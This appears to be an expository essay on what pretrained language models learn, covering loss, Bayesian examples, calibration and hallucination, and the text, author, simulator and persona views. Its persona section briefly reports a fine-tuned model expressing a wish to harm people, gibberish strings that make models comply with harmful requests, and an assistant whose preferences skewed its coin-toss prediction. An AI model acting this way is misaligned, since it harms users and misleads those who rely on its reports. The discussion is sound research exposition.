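# What a pretrained language model is predicting

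## What next-token training settles and what it leaves open

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. To generate text, one draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the document and runs the program again. Engineers fix a long list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

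In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of documents and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that this stage used 5.93 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 7B and 8 trillion for SmolLM3, both openly documented models. The result is a base model. Companies usually train a base model further before releasing it as a chat assistant, and this later training can change what its probabilities mean.

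A base model is trained only on text, but people wrote that text, often about events. A model that continues weather reports well might have learned how weather reports are usually worded, how weather reporters write, or something about the weather. Researchers still disagree about which description fits, because all three can produce the same predictions on the training documents.

### The loss and its minimum

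Researchers usually treat the training documents as random draws from a probability distribution over token sequences, called the training distribution and written p below. The model's own distribution is written q. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, the classic statistical problem of approximating an unknown distribution from samples of it.

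Developers measure the quality of the approximation with the cross-entropy loss. If the text so far is s and the model gave the actual next token w probability q(w | s), the loss on that token is log 1/q(w | s). With base-2 logarithms the loss is in bits, so a token given probability one half has a loss of 1 bit, a token given one eighth has a loss of 3 bits, and a token the model was certain of has a loss of 0. Usually more than one token could reasonably come next. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives the example "The food was", after which a model could reasonably favour "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". The model's average loss depends on how it divides the probability among them.

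Now average the loss over the tokens that can follow s, each weighted by how often it really does. Since log 1/q equals log 1/p plus log p/q, the average splits into two parts:

Σ p(w | s) log 1/q(w | s) = Σ p(w | s) log 1/p(w | s) + Σ p(w | s) log [p(w | s)/q(w | s)]

The sum containing log 1/p is the entropy of the next token. It measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The sum containing log p/q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence). *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains it as the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from one distribution with a code designed for another. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same.

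Saunshi and colleagues state as a proposition that the unique minimiser of the expected loss returns the true conditional distribution of the next word for every context that occurs with non-zero probability. A model that reached this minimum would give each continuation exactly the probability it has in the training distribution, and so would reproduce the errors and habits in that distribution.

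Scaling up a model does not lower the floor on its loss. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, attributes the floor to information that bears on the continuation but is absent from the text so far, such as the writer's purpose or taste. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a particular word doesn't show how much of it is floor and how much is the model's shortfall. Separating the two would require knowing the true distribution of human text, which nobody knows.

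Real models do not reach the minimum loss. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. They show that, for facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays, the share a base model gets wrong should be at least the share that appears only once in training. Predictions are also least stable for rare material. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared small base models (14 to 410 million parameters) that differed only in the random numbers used in training. If the models had fit the training distribution perfectly, their predictions would have been identical. For a stretch of early training, their predictions grew less alike even as each model's loss kept falling, and on infrequent tokens they finished further apart than they had started.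 The larger models converged again faster, so the finding may not fully apply to models thousands of times the size.

### Prompts that the training data do not cover

The proposition of Saunshi and colleagues is restricted to contexts that occur with non-zero probability. The expected loss is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs, so a context with probability zero contributes nothing, whatever the model predicts there. Such a context also has no true conditional distribution, because that would be calculated from the documents containing the context, and there are none. The model still returns probabilities when someone enters such a context as a prompt.

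Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small Transformer (the network design behind most language models) on an artificial language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Every string therefore obeys two rules, that the counts match and that no a comes after a b. They then gave the model prompts such as "abaa", which already break the ordering rule but can still end with matching counts. These prompts have probability zero under the training distribution. The model ended the string with matching counts in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. The researchers also trained two variants with an added training signal, one meant to encourage balancing on such prompts and one meant to spoil it. Both variants reached the same minimal loss on held-out text as the original model, but they balanced the counts at very different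 rates from the original and from each other.

The loss therefore cannot explain the 43.7%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive biases, the tendencies that come from the architecture and training procedure regardless of the data. A follow-up, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), compared network designs. On a language whose strings start with b and contain an even number of a's, an LSTM, a Mamba model and a Transformer reached almost the same test loss (0.276, 0.274 and 0.277). On prompts that wrongly started with a, they kept the number of a's even 86%, 59% and 45% of the time, where chance is 50%. These figures need some caution because the Transformer's results varied widely from run to run and the three designs also differed on ordinary prompts. The differences on ordinary prompts suggest that a nearly equal loss can hide differences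 inside the training distribution as well as outside it.

Training loss depends very little on a model's predictions in rare contexts, even if every sequence has non-zero probability and the minimiser is therefore unique. Natural language may meet that condition, since almost any string has some tiny chance of appearing somewhere on the internet. But suppose a model's loss is 10 bits higher than it needs to be in one context in a billion. Its average loss rises by only a hundred-millionth of a bit, which is too little to notice. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Starting from an idealised training distribution that has this ability, they construct another that lacks it but is arbitrarily close in KL divergence. They alter the continuations of a few long, prompt-like sequences, which are so improbable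 that the change barely affects the divergence. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that ordinary training would ever find it, and the models people actually use do learn from examples in the prompt.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that if we know only that a model did well on a prediction task, its behaviour on unfamiliar prompts could be anything. To predict that behaviour, we need a view about what the model has learned.

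### A newspaper that prefers rain

To prompt a base model is to condition it. For a prompt x and a continuation y, the ideal answer is p(y | x) = p(xy)/p(x): of all the documents that begin with x, the share that go on with y. Often the continuation depends on something that the prompt leaves out, such as yesterday's weather or the name of the publication. Call this hidden state z. Bayes' rule gives its probability in the light of the prompt, and the prediction is then an average over the possibilities:

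p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z)/p(x), and p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Most of the dispute arises because an ideal predictor's output equals that average whether or not anything inside the predictor represents z.

In a certain town it rains on 20% of days. The local newspaper prints a weather report on 90% of wet days but only 10% of dry ones, because dry weather is less newsworthy. Every report is accurate. Over 1,000 days, the 200 wet days yield 180 reports of rain and the 800 dry days yield 80 reports of dry weather, so 69% of the 260 reports are of rain. Bayes' rule gives the same figure: (0.9 × 0.2) / 0.26 ≈ 0.69, where 0.26 is the overall chance of a report on a given day.

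Train a model on this newspaper, then prompt it with the opening of a weather report. Which number has it learned, 20% or 69%?

Training determines the model's output on that prompt by pushing it towards 69%, the rate in the newspaper's reports. A predictor that gives 69% has an average loss of 0.89 bits per report, which is the entropy and therefore the minimum. A predictor that gives the town's real rate of 20% has an average loss of 1.71 bits, and the difference of 0.82 bits is its KL divergence from the newspaper's distribution. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) makes a similar point with a biased coin. The probability that a text says "heads" depends on the habits of people who write about coins as well as on the coin, and it matches the coin's bias only if the texts report tosses faithfully and in their true proportions. The newspaper's reports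 are all true, but its selection of what to report makes the rate in its archive differ from the town's real rate.

The training loss doesn't determine what the model stores to produce 69%. One predictor could store the number 0.69 and attach it to the wording of weather reports. Another could store the rate of rain (0.2) and the newspaper's reporting rates (0.9 and 0.1), and calculate 0.69 from them each time. Both would have the same loss on every report the newspaper prints. But they could differ on a prompt unlike anything in the archive, such as the log of a rain gauge that someone reads every day. The second predictor could leave out the newspaper's reporting rates and predict 20%, while the first would predict 69% or whatever else its inductive biases produce.

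Even a very good model need not learn the rate of rain and the newspaper's reporting habits separately, because the archive does not contain enough information to determine them. In the archive, 18% of days have a report of rain and 8% have a report of dry weather. If nothing else in the paper depends on the weather, any rate of rain between 18% and 92% fits those figures, given a suitable habit of reporting. For example, the archive would look the same if it rained on half of all days and the newspaper reported the weather on 36% of wet days and 16% of dry ones.

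Other documents can supply the missing information. If the data also includes a gazette that prints the weather every day, it contains the true rate of rain. The ideal prediction is then 20% for a prompt that names the gazette and 69% for one that names the newspaper. For a prompt that names neither, the publication is part of the hidden state, and the ideal prediction is 30%, because 380 of the 1,260 reports over the 1,000 days say rain. A predictor could still store a separate figure for each publication without representing the weather that both describe. As the number of publications grows, it seems more economical to store one rate of rain and each publication's reporting habits, and a preference for economy might lead training to that solution. That is a claim about inductive biases, though, and needs its own evidence.

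### Four views of what the model predicts

There are four main views of what a base model has learned. On the text view, it has learned how strings of tokens continue, and we need not suppose that anything more lies behind its predictions. On the author view, it infers who is probably writing and predicts what that person would write next. Hubinger and colleagues defend the view that the model predicts the world as its data recorded it, so it represents both events and the whole process that turns them into training text. On the broadest view, the model is a general inductor, which assigns some probability to every process that could have produced its data, including a computer simulation.

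The choice between these views matters to anyone who prompts a model for information. A visitor who takes the 69% as the town's actual rate of rain overestimates it by a factor of more than three. How the visitor should try to get a better answer depends on which view is right. If the model has learned only text, the best hope is to word the prompt like documents that state the rate correctly. If it predicts authors, the prompt should suggest a writer who knows the rate and has reason to give it. If it represents the weather and the newspaper's habit separately, a prompt that describes a complete record, like the rain gauge log, may get the true rate even though no such record was in the training data. If it is a general inductor, such an unusual prompt may also change its inference about which process produces its data, so the answer could change for reasons unrelated to rain.

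## The view that the model predicts text and nothing behind it

On the text view, a base model has learned a probability distribution over strings, and its predictions about rain are only predictions about the word "rain". The best argument for this view is that a model can reach the minimum loss without representing the weather, as in the newspaper example, so anyone who claims that a model does represent it needs further evidence. The view allows the model to be complicated, since the distribution of everything people write is very complicated and a good approximation of it would be too.

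### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument for a limit on what a model can learn from text comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They separate form, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Those intentions usually concern something outside language, as when someone says "open the window" and wants a window opened. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on form alone cannot learn the relation, because its data contains only the form.

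Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, living alone on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can send the kind of praise B gave to earlier inventions. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, the octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and the old messages contain nothing similar enough to copy.

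The story supports a claim about behaviour, that the octopus will fail when something new happens, and a claim about meaning, that even its successful replies mean something only because A interprets them. The behavioural claim depends heavily on how little the octopus has overheard. A base model's training data contain a lot of advice about bears, so the model could probably continue A's message with something useful. That would not refute the claim about meaning, since Bender and Koller could say that the reader supplies the meaning of the model's text too.

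The claim about meaning matters less, though, to someone who wants to know how often it rains. A predictor could store the town's rate of rain without connecting its symbol for rain to actual water. The octopus could likewise work out that something on the islands comes and goes in a regular pattern and affects what A and B write, without knowing that it is the weather. So one can accept the argument about meaning and still think that a predictor represents the hidden state behind its text.

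Bender and Koller also accept that a model can learn some meaning from form if the data include another record of what the form is about. Their example is computer code with tests that specify the correct results. Web text contains many such records, including programs printed beside their output and tables of measurements. How much meaning a model can learn from them is an empirical question that the thought experiment can't settle.

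### Estimating a distribution and predicting a response

If a model has learned a distribution over strings, its probabilities may not be the ones a user wants. Wagner and Abend distinguish distribution estimation, where the goal is to match how often each output occurs, from response prediction, where the goal is to return the single best output. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that estimates the distribution of accurate reports of its tosses should output "heads" with probability 0.6. Someone trying to guess the next toss should say "heads" every time and will be right 60% of the time. If they instead guessed "heads" on a random 60% of tosses and "tails" on the rest, they would be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

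The same base model can give both kinds of answer, because people write both kinds of text. If the prompt implies that a witness is reporting a toss, the model should ideally give "heads" a probability of 0.6. If the prompt asks a sensible forecaster who knows the coin for a best guess, that probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend make the same point about grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should divide its probability between "is" and "are" roughly as writers do. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should give nearly all the probability to the more common word. They argue that researchers who treat the difference between the two answers as a defect in the model are comparing different tasks.

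Neither task gives the real frequency of events when the reports are a biased sample, as the newspaper's are. Wagner and Abend distinguish the source distribution, which produced the data, from the target distribution, which the user wants. A user could ask the model to state the real frequency in words, but they note that this depends heavily on the model's quality, since the model would have to infer something other than the frequencies in its training data.

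### Probable answers to deterministic tasks

We might expect a model of text to favour ordinary sentences even when a task has one correct answer, regardless of how probable that answer is as text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models. Both had been trained further after pretraining, so the results are indirect evidence about base models.

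One task used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Anyone who can decode one message letter by letter should be able to decode any other. The researchers took sentences from a news site, swapped some words for unlikely ones of the same length, and shuffled the words to produce very improbable text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but 13% of the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time if it was an improbable one.

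McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) P(output)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every wrong sentence, so the second factor makes no difference. If the decoding is uncertain, several sentences remain possible and the second factor favours the most ordinary one. The errors fit this explanation. The researchers encoded sentences with a single odd word, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 returned "own" instead of "owl". It also replaced "beige" with "big" in "a very beige responsibility".

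The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 applied the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, (9/5)x + 32, correctly in 33% of cases, but it never got (7/5)x + 31 right. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse order with 32%. For numbers, web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4's accuracies were 82% and 80% respectively, so sorting backwards does not seem to be harder in itself.

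These results come from older models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems before answering. On the original tasks, o1-preview did almost as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4. When the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort lists of words that all began with "i", it did worse on the rare versions. The probability of the answer also still affected its performance. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, and it used more tokens on the improbable ones.

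A direct repetition of the experiment on models from 2025 and 2026 is hard to find. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports the closest test, which used similar ciphers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded correctly, but in its written reasoning it often questioned its answer because the text "does not make sense in English". It failed to encode a message. The comment about English resembles the earlier effect, but it is not a measured difference in accuracy.

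The cipher results show that the frequency of text can affect a model's performance on tasks that seem unrelated to it, but they are weak evidence that the model represents nothing else. A person decoding a smudged message would also lean towards the sentence that people usually write, and so would a predictor that represented authors or the world. McCoy and colleagues say that some tasks are harder for these models than others. They don't claim that the models are incapable of the harder tasks, or that a model calculates the two factors in Bayes' rule.

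### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

A model that matches the distribution of text can also produce false statements, even when every training document is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for what they call arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule. Their example is the statement that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They call a plausible but false statement of this kind a hallucination.

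"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" assumes that the model is calibrated, or nearly so. The statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the training distribution. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic result in statistics, uses the share of training documents whose fact appears nowhere else in the data to estimate the probability that the next document will report a fact that isn't in the data. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly that much probability to statements that aren't in its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false.

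In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

rate of false statements ≥ M − C − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here M is the share of facts seen once, C is the model's miscalibration, R is the ratio of true statements to false ones, and n is the number of documents. Suppose 100 million posts each report one lunch, 20 million of those lunches appear only once, and there are a million plausible false lunches for every true one. Then M is 0.2. For a perfectly calibrated model and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0006, so at least 19.9% of the lunches the model generates will be false. With only 1,000 posts, the last term would be almost 0.2, which would cancel nearly all of M and bring the lower bound close to zero.

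A model could avoid these errors by repeating only lunches from its training data. Those lunches would then make up 100% of its output but only about 80% of new posts, so its miscalibration would be about 0.2 and the lower bound would fall to zero. Kalai and Vempala construct a calibrated model whose rate of false statements is no higher than M, so in general the lower bound cannot be raised much.

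The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If people have regular habits, a model can learn them and make fewer errors. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must make some false statements from the claim about how often it makes them. It also points out that, under a weaker version of the assumption, the theorem guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the weights on M and C varied considerably with the model's type, its capacity and the data. The formula therefore predicts the exact error rate of a particular model poorly.

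It also doesn't cover every kind of error. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get 17 < 252395 wrong, since a rule determines the answer. They say the same of references to published articles, which usually appear in several places. Language models are notorious for inventing references, but this must have some other cause, perhaps that the models lack the capacity to store so many titles.

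Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to errors in general, including answers to prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". They turn the model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They test it on a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

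error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − V/E − d

where V is the number of valid statements and d is a measure of miscalibration. Take a model that has no information about some people's birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. The classifier rejects every date, so it is wrong about all the valid statements, which make up half the test. With d equal to zero, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A random guess at a birthday is indeed wrong 364 times in 365.

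Wagner and Abend object to judging question-answering models by their calibration. A model that is 60% confident in an answer may do best to give it every time, so how often it gives an answer need not match its confidence in that answer. This limits what the theorem implies for chat assistants. The objection is weaker for a base model that generates text freely, because pretraining rewards matching the frequencies in the training text.

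The theorem supports part of the text view by showing that matching text can conflict with stating truths. But the proof does not depend on what is inside the model. Even a predictor with a detailed representation of the town could not determine what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch, and it would have to invent lunches at the same rate to stay calibrated.

### The argument from capability

The main objection to the text view is that token statistics can't explain what good models do. Hubinger and colleagues list "a loose collection of heuristics" and "a generative model of token transitions" as rivals to their own view that the model predicts the world. They accept that some versions of the heuristics hypothesis remain plausible, but say any version must account for induction heads, which are mechanisms inside a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability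 of whatever followed it. An induction head can continue a repeated sequence that never appeared in training, which a table of memorised phrases could not do.

Simple counting also fails because most contexts longer than three tokens will never have occurred before, so the model has to generalise. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ different three-token sequences, a thousand times the number of tokens in a training set of 8 trillion. Kalai and Vempala note that older models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were naturally calibrated on individual tokens but mostly generated gibberish. Modern models have learned much more than which words tend to follow which.

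These points rule out a crude version of the text view. But an induction head works entirely on patterns in text, and many more complicated mechanisms could too. Showing that the model generalises is therefore not enough to show that it represents what the text is about. That takes a further argument, like the one Hubinger and colleagues make against the author view. They argue that what people write depends on their surroundings, so a highly capable predictor of their writing needs to understand those surroundings. The same reasoning applies to a model of strings.

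The argument assumes that the model performs well on prompts whose answers it could not get from similar documents. A correct account of a famous battle is poor evidence, because thousands of pages describe it. The argument also assumes that representing events is a more efficient way to predict text than storing many textual regularities, and that training finds the more efficient solution. Experiments by Reizinger and colleagues give some reason for caution about this last assumption, since their models reached the same loss but behaved differently on unfamiliar prompts.

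The text view is distinct only if it implies that no part of the model tracks the state of the world separately from the wording. Researchers test this when they probe models for board positions, maps and orbits. A defender of the view can also accept that the model performs elaborate computations and describe them all as ways of calculating a distribution over strings. But that description would fit any predictor, including one that stored the rate of rain, so it gives no information about what the model contains.

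## The view that the model predicts the author of a text

The web text used for training is full of contradictions because its writers disagree, but a single document usually has one writer, whose opinions and aims stay fairly stable throughout. A good guess about the writer therefore helps to predict the rest of the document. A defender of the text view could accept this, but the author view also holds that the model internally represents the writer and that this representation affects what the model generates.

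### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrates the idea on an artificial encyclopedia in which every article has one author. A third of the authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, even where the two conflict. Each article lists ten statements its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small LSTM on them, without labeling who wrote each one.

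The trained model's articles contradicted one another, as the originals did. But of the individual articles, 31% were consistent with an author who believes A, 33% with one who believes B, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model from the average internal state for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

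Andreas claims, based on this and earlier experiments, that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of other people the text mentions. Andreas also claims that these representations influence the model's output much as a person's state of mind influences what they write. The encyclopedia is weak evidence for the claim about real authors, because its authors are only sets of statements. A model that records the statements so far already has all the available information about who is writing.

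Andreas describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained an LSTM on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron came to distinguish positive from negative reviews, and it classified film reviews with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held the neuron at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote positive or negative reviews to match. But a reviewer's attitude is a small part of their state of mind, and it shows plainly in their choice of words.

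Andreas also discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them, and it fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave away any answers. The model must therefore have stored some correct answers that it did not give by default, which makes sense if it was predicting a typical writer.

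Models also write things that no coherent author would. In one sample that Andreas quotes, from a version of GPT-3 with further training, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but then remembers that she always made it for them in childhood. Andreas suggests that such failures arise partly because the training data rarely state what an author believes or wants. The model has to learn these hidden variables from the text alone, and models trained this way often learn the wrong ones.

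### The simulator and its characters

In 2022, some AI safety researchers began to describe base models as simulators. They distinguish the trained model, which is the rule that generates a text, from the characters in the text, which they call simulacra. Applying the rule repeatedly may produce a text in which a smuggler plans a route or a doctor gives advice. The fact that the smuggler has a plan does not imply that the model has one.

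Proponents compare the rule to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but a wrong answer doesn't show a fault in them, since another student under the same laws may get it right. A wrong answer from a model may show only that the prompt produced a character who didn't know the answer. The TruthfulQA results fit this account well. They also show why it is hard to measure what a base model knows, since there may always be a better prompt that nobody has tried.

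Proponents use the same distinction to argue that a base model need not have goals of its own. It has to predict documents written by people with incompatible aims. It also never generates text during pretraining that could affect later documents, so training gives it no incentive to make those documents easier to predict. Proponents conclude that a predictor can simulate characters with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. Hubinger and colleagues think this claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is basically right.

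The simulator view is broader than the simplest version of the author view because simulacra need not be people. For example, a model can continue the log of an automatic weather station, which has no beliefs or desires. Proponents also think that a model does more than store impressions of the people in its training data. A prompt can use familiar words to describe a person and a room that no document has described, and the model can continue the scene.

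Proponents acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with physics. In physics, a complete description of the present contains everything that affects what happens next, but a page of text leaves out most of what led its author to choose the next word. Many different rules could also fit the training documents but give different predictions for other text, as the experiments on artificial languages showed.

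### Anthropic's persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, apply these ideas to AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. They propose that during pretraining a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, compares the personas to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss although he isn't real.

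Marks and colleagues illustrate the claim about pretraining with a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. They say that completing the story requires modeling what Linda and David each believe and want, as well as the story's implicit author. The example alone can't show this, because workplace rivalry is a common plot and the model may have learned how such stories usually go.

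Evidence from inside the models is more informative. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in the internal activity of AI assistants that measures how closely the current character resembles the Assistant. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Later training therefore appears to have used a distinction between characters that pretraining had already produced. Marks and colleagues caution that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make evidence for their theory easier to find than evidence against it.

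Supporters of this view also cite models that have had further training. A model trained to write insecure code may later express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. On the persona account, the training examples are evidence about what sort of character would write such code, and a malicious character fits them. (The same reasoning covers a model that learns to use old bird names and then answers as if it were living in the nineteenth century.) Critics say the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well, since most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. Defenders reply that the security flaws in the examples have no apparent reason, so they look deliberate. Still, predictions made before the experiment would be more convincing.

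An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows why results from assistants need not apply to base models. In their prompt, a user promises to toss a coin to decide whether the Assistant must do a harmless probability problem or a task it would strongly prefer not to do, and the text stops just before the result. In one version, where heads meant the harmless task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions, its base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. The assistant's preferences thus affected even its prediction of a coin toss, an effect the base model didn't show.

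Marks and colleagues discuss several observations that seem to count against their account:

- Assistants make mistakes that people rarely make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.
- Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then corrected itself.
- Certain strings of near-gibberish make models comply with harmful requests, though it is hard to imagine a character who would find them persuasive.

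They explain all of these as failed attempts to simulate a character. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have intended the mistake or may not have known better, but is writing a character either way. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any strange output could count as a failed simulation unless one specifies beforehand which failures to expect from the model's limited abilities.

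### Averaging over authors

Critics of the word "simulator" object that it suggests a model picks one author and plays that part. A predictor that minimises its loss instead averages over everyone who might have written the prompt. For example, an opening paragraph may almost certainly come from a satirical newspaper but give no clue about which staff member wrote it.

Suppose that the town newspaper prints unsigned letters about the rain. A farmer writes half of them and a hotel owner writes the other half. Whenever the farmer mentions rain, he calls it "welcome" with probability 0.9 and "dreadful" with probability 0.1. The hotel owner's probabilities are the other way round. Nothing else in the letters distinguishes the two. At the first mention of rain, the ideal predictor gives "welcome" a probability of

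0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Neither writer uses the words equally often, so the prediction matches neither of them. It is still the best available, with an average loss of 1 bit. A predictor that used one writer's probabilities would average 1.74 bits, because half the time it would give a low probability to the word that appears. Training therefore pushes a model away from imitating a single author when the text doesn't reveal who is writing.

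If the model generates a letter and happens to draw "welcome" for the first mention of rain, that word becomes evidence about the writer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer is the farmer rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The table shows what happens if the model keeps drawing the same word.

| Text so far | Probability that the farmer is writing | Probability that the next word is "welcome" |
|---|---|---|
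| No mention of rain | 50% | 50% |
| "welcome" once | 90% | 82% |
| "welcome" twice | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| "welcome" three times | 99.9% | 89.9% |

After three mentions, the prediction almost matches the farmer's habits. If the first few words had been "dreadful", the letter would have come to read like the hotel owner's. Every prediction is still an average over the two writers, but one of them soon has nearly all the weight. If we generate many letters, about half will read like the farmer's and half like the hotel owner's, as in the newspaper.

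A model that kept giving each word a probability of 0.5 would write letters that resembled neither writer's. In a real letter with ten mentions of rain, one of the two words appears at least eight times with probability 93%, compared with 11% in a letter from this model. A model therefore gets a lower loss by keeping track of the author as evidence accumulates. But it could do this by counting the two words, so the example does not show that it must represent a farmer.

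Defenders of the author view can accept the averaging. Some proponents of the simulator view say they always had in mind a range of possible worlds that narrows as the text continues. Andreas says that a model starts uncommitted to any set of beliefs and becomes committed to one as it draws each token. If it writes that rutabagas are sentient, it must then predict what else a person with that opinion would believe. *The persona selection model* likewise describes pretraining as teaching "a distribution over personas", and does not claim that even the Assistant is a single consistent character.

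The objection therefore corrects the wording of the view more than it refutes it. The correction matters because someone who reads one generated letter may think they have learned the model's opinion of rain, when another run could have produced the opposite opinion. Defenders of the view answer that the word "predictor" can also mislead, by making people imagine an agent that wants to predict well and forget the difference between the model and its characters.

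### Good predictions and bad texts

The same critics also argue that a model can predict very well and still generate text that no author would write. For example, a good model could be altered to give a probability of 1% at every step to a new token that never occurs in the training data, and to repeat that token forever once it has appeared. The loss would rise by only log 1/0.99, or about 0.015 bits per token. But the chance of generating 1,000 tokens without the new one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so almost every long text would end with that token repeating.

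If a text is easier to check than to write, a model can generate badly without raising its training loss. Suppose that every training document consists of a code calculated from 30 random tokens, followed by those tokens, and that working backwards from the code to the tokens is practically impossible. A model could check whether the code and the tokens match, but it could not generate a matching pair. It could therefore recognise its own output by the mismatch and continue it in any way. This would not affect the training loss, because the code and the tokens match in every training document.

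A perfect predictor would not behave like this. For real models, the examples show that a low loss allows such behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces it. The LSTM that Andreas trained reproduced its three kinds of author in nearly the right proportions, although its articles were very short. However, base models often fall into repetitive loops in long texts, and it is unclear whether this comes from the gap between prediction and generation that the critics describe.

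### Authors and their surroundings

Hubinger and colleagues object that what people write depends on their surroundings. This objection applies to the idea that a model simulates just one person at a time. The farmer may call rain "welcome" every time during a drought and hardly ever during a flood, in which case his 90% would be an average over seasons. A letter that mentions empty reservoirs should change the prediction, but a model that used only the farmer's general character would not make that change.

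Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to represent the author's immediate surroundings fairly accurately and more distant events only roughly, because more detail brings smaller and smaller improvements in prediction.

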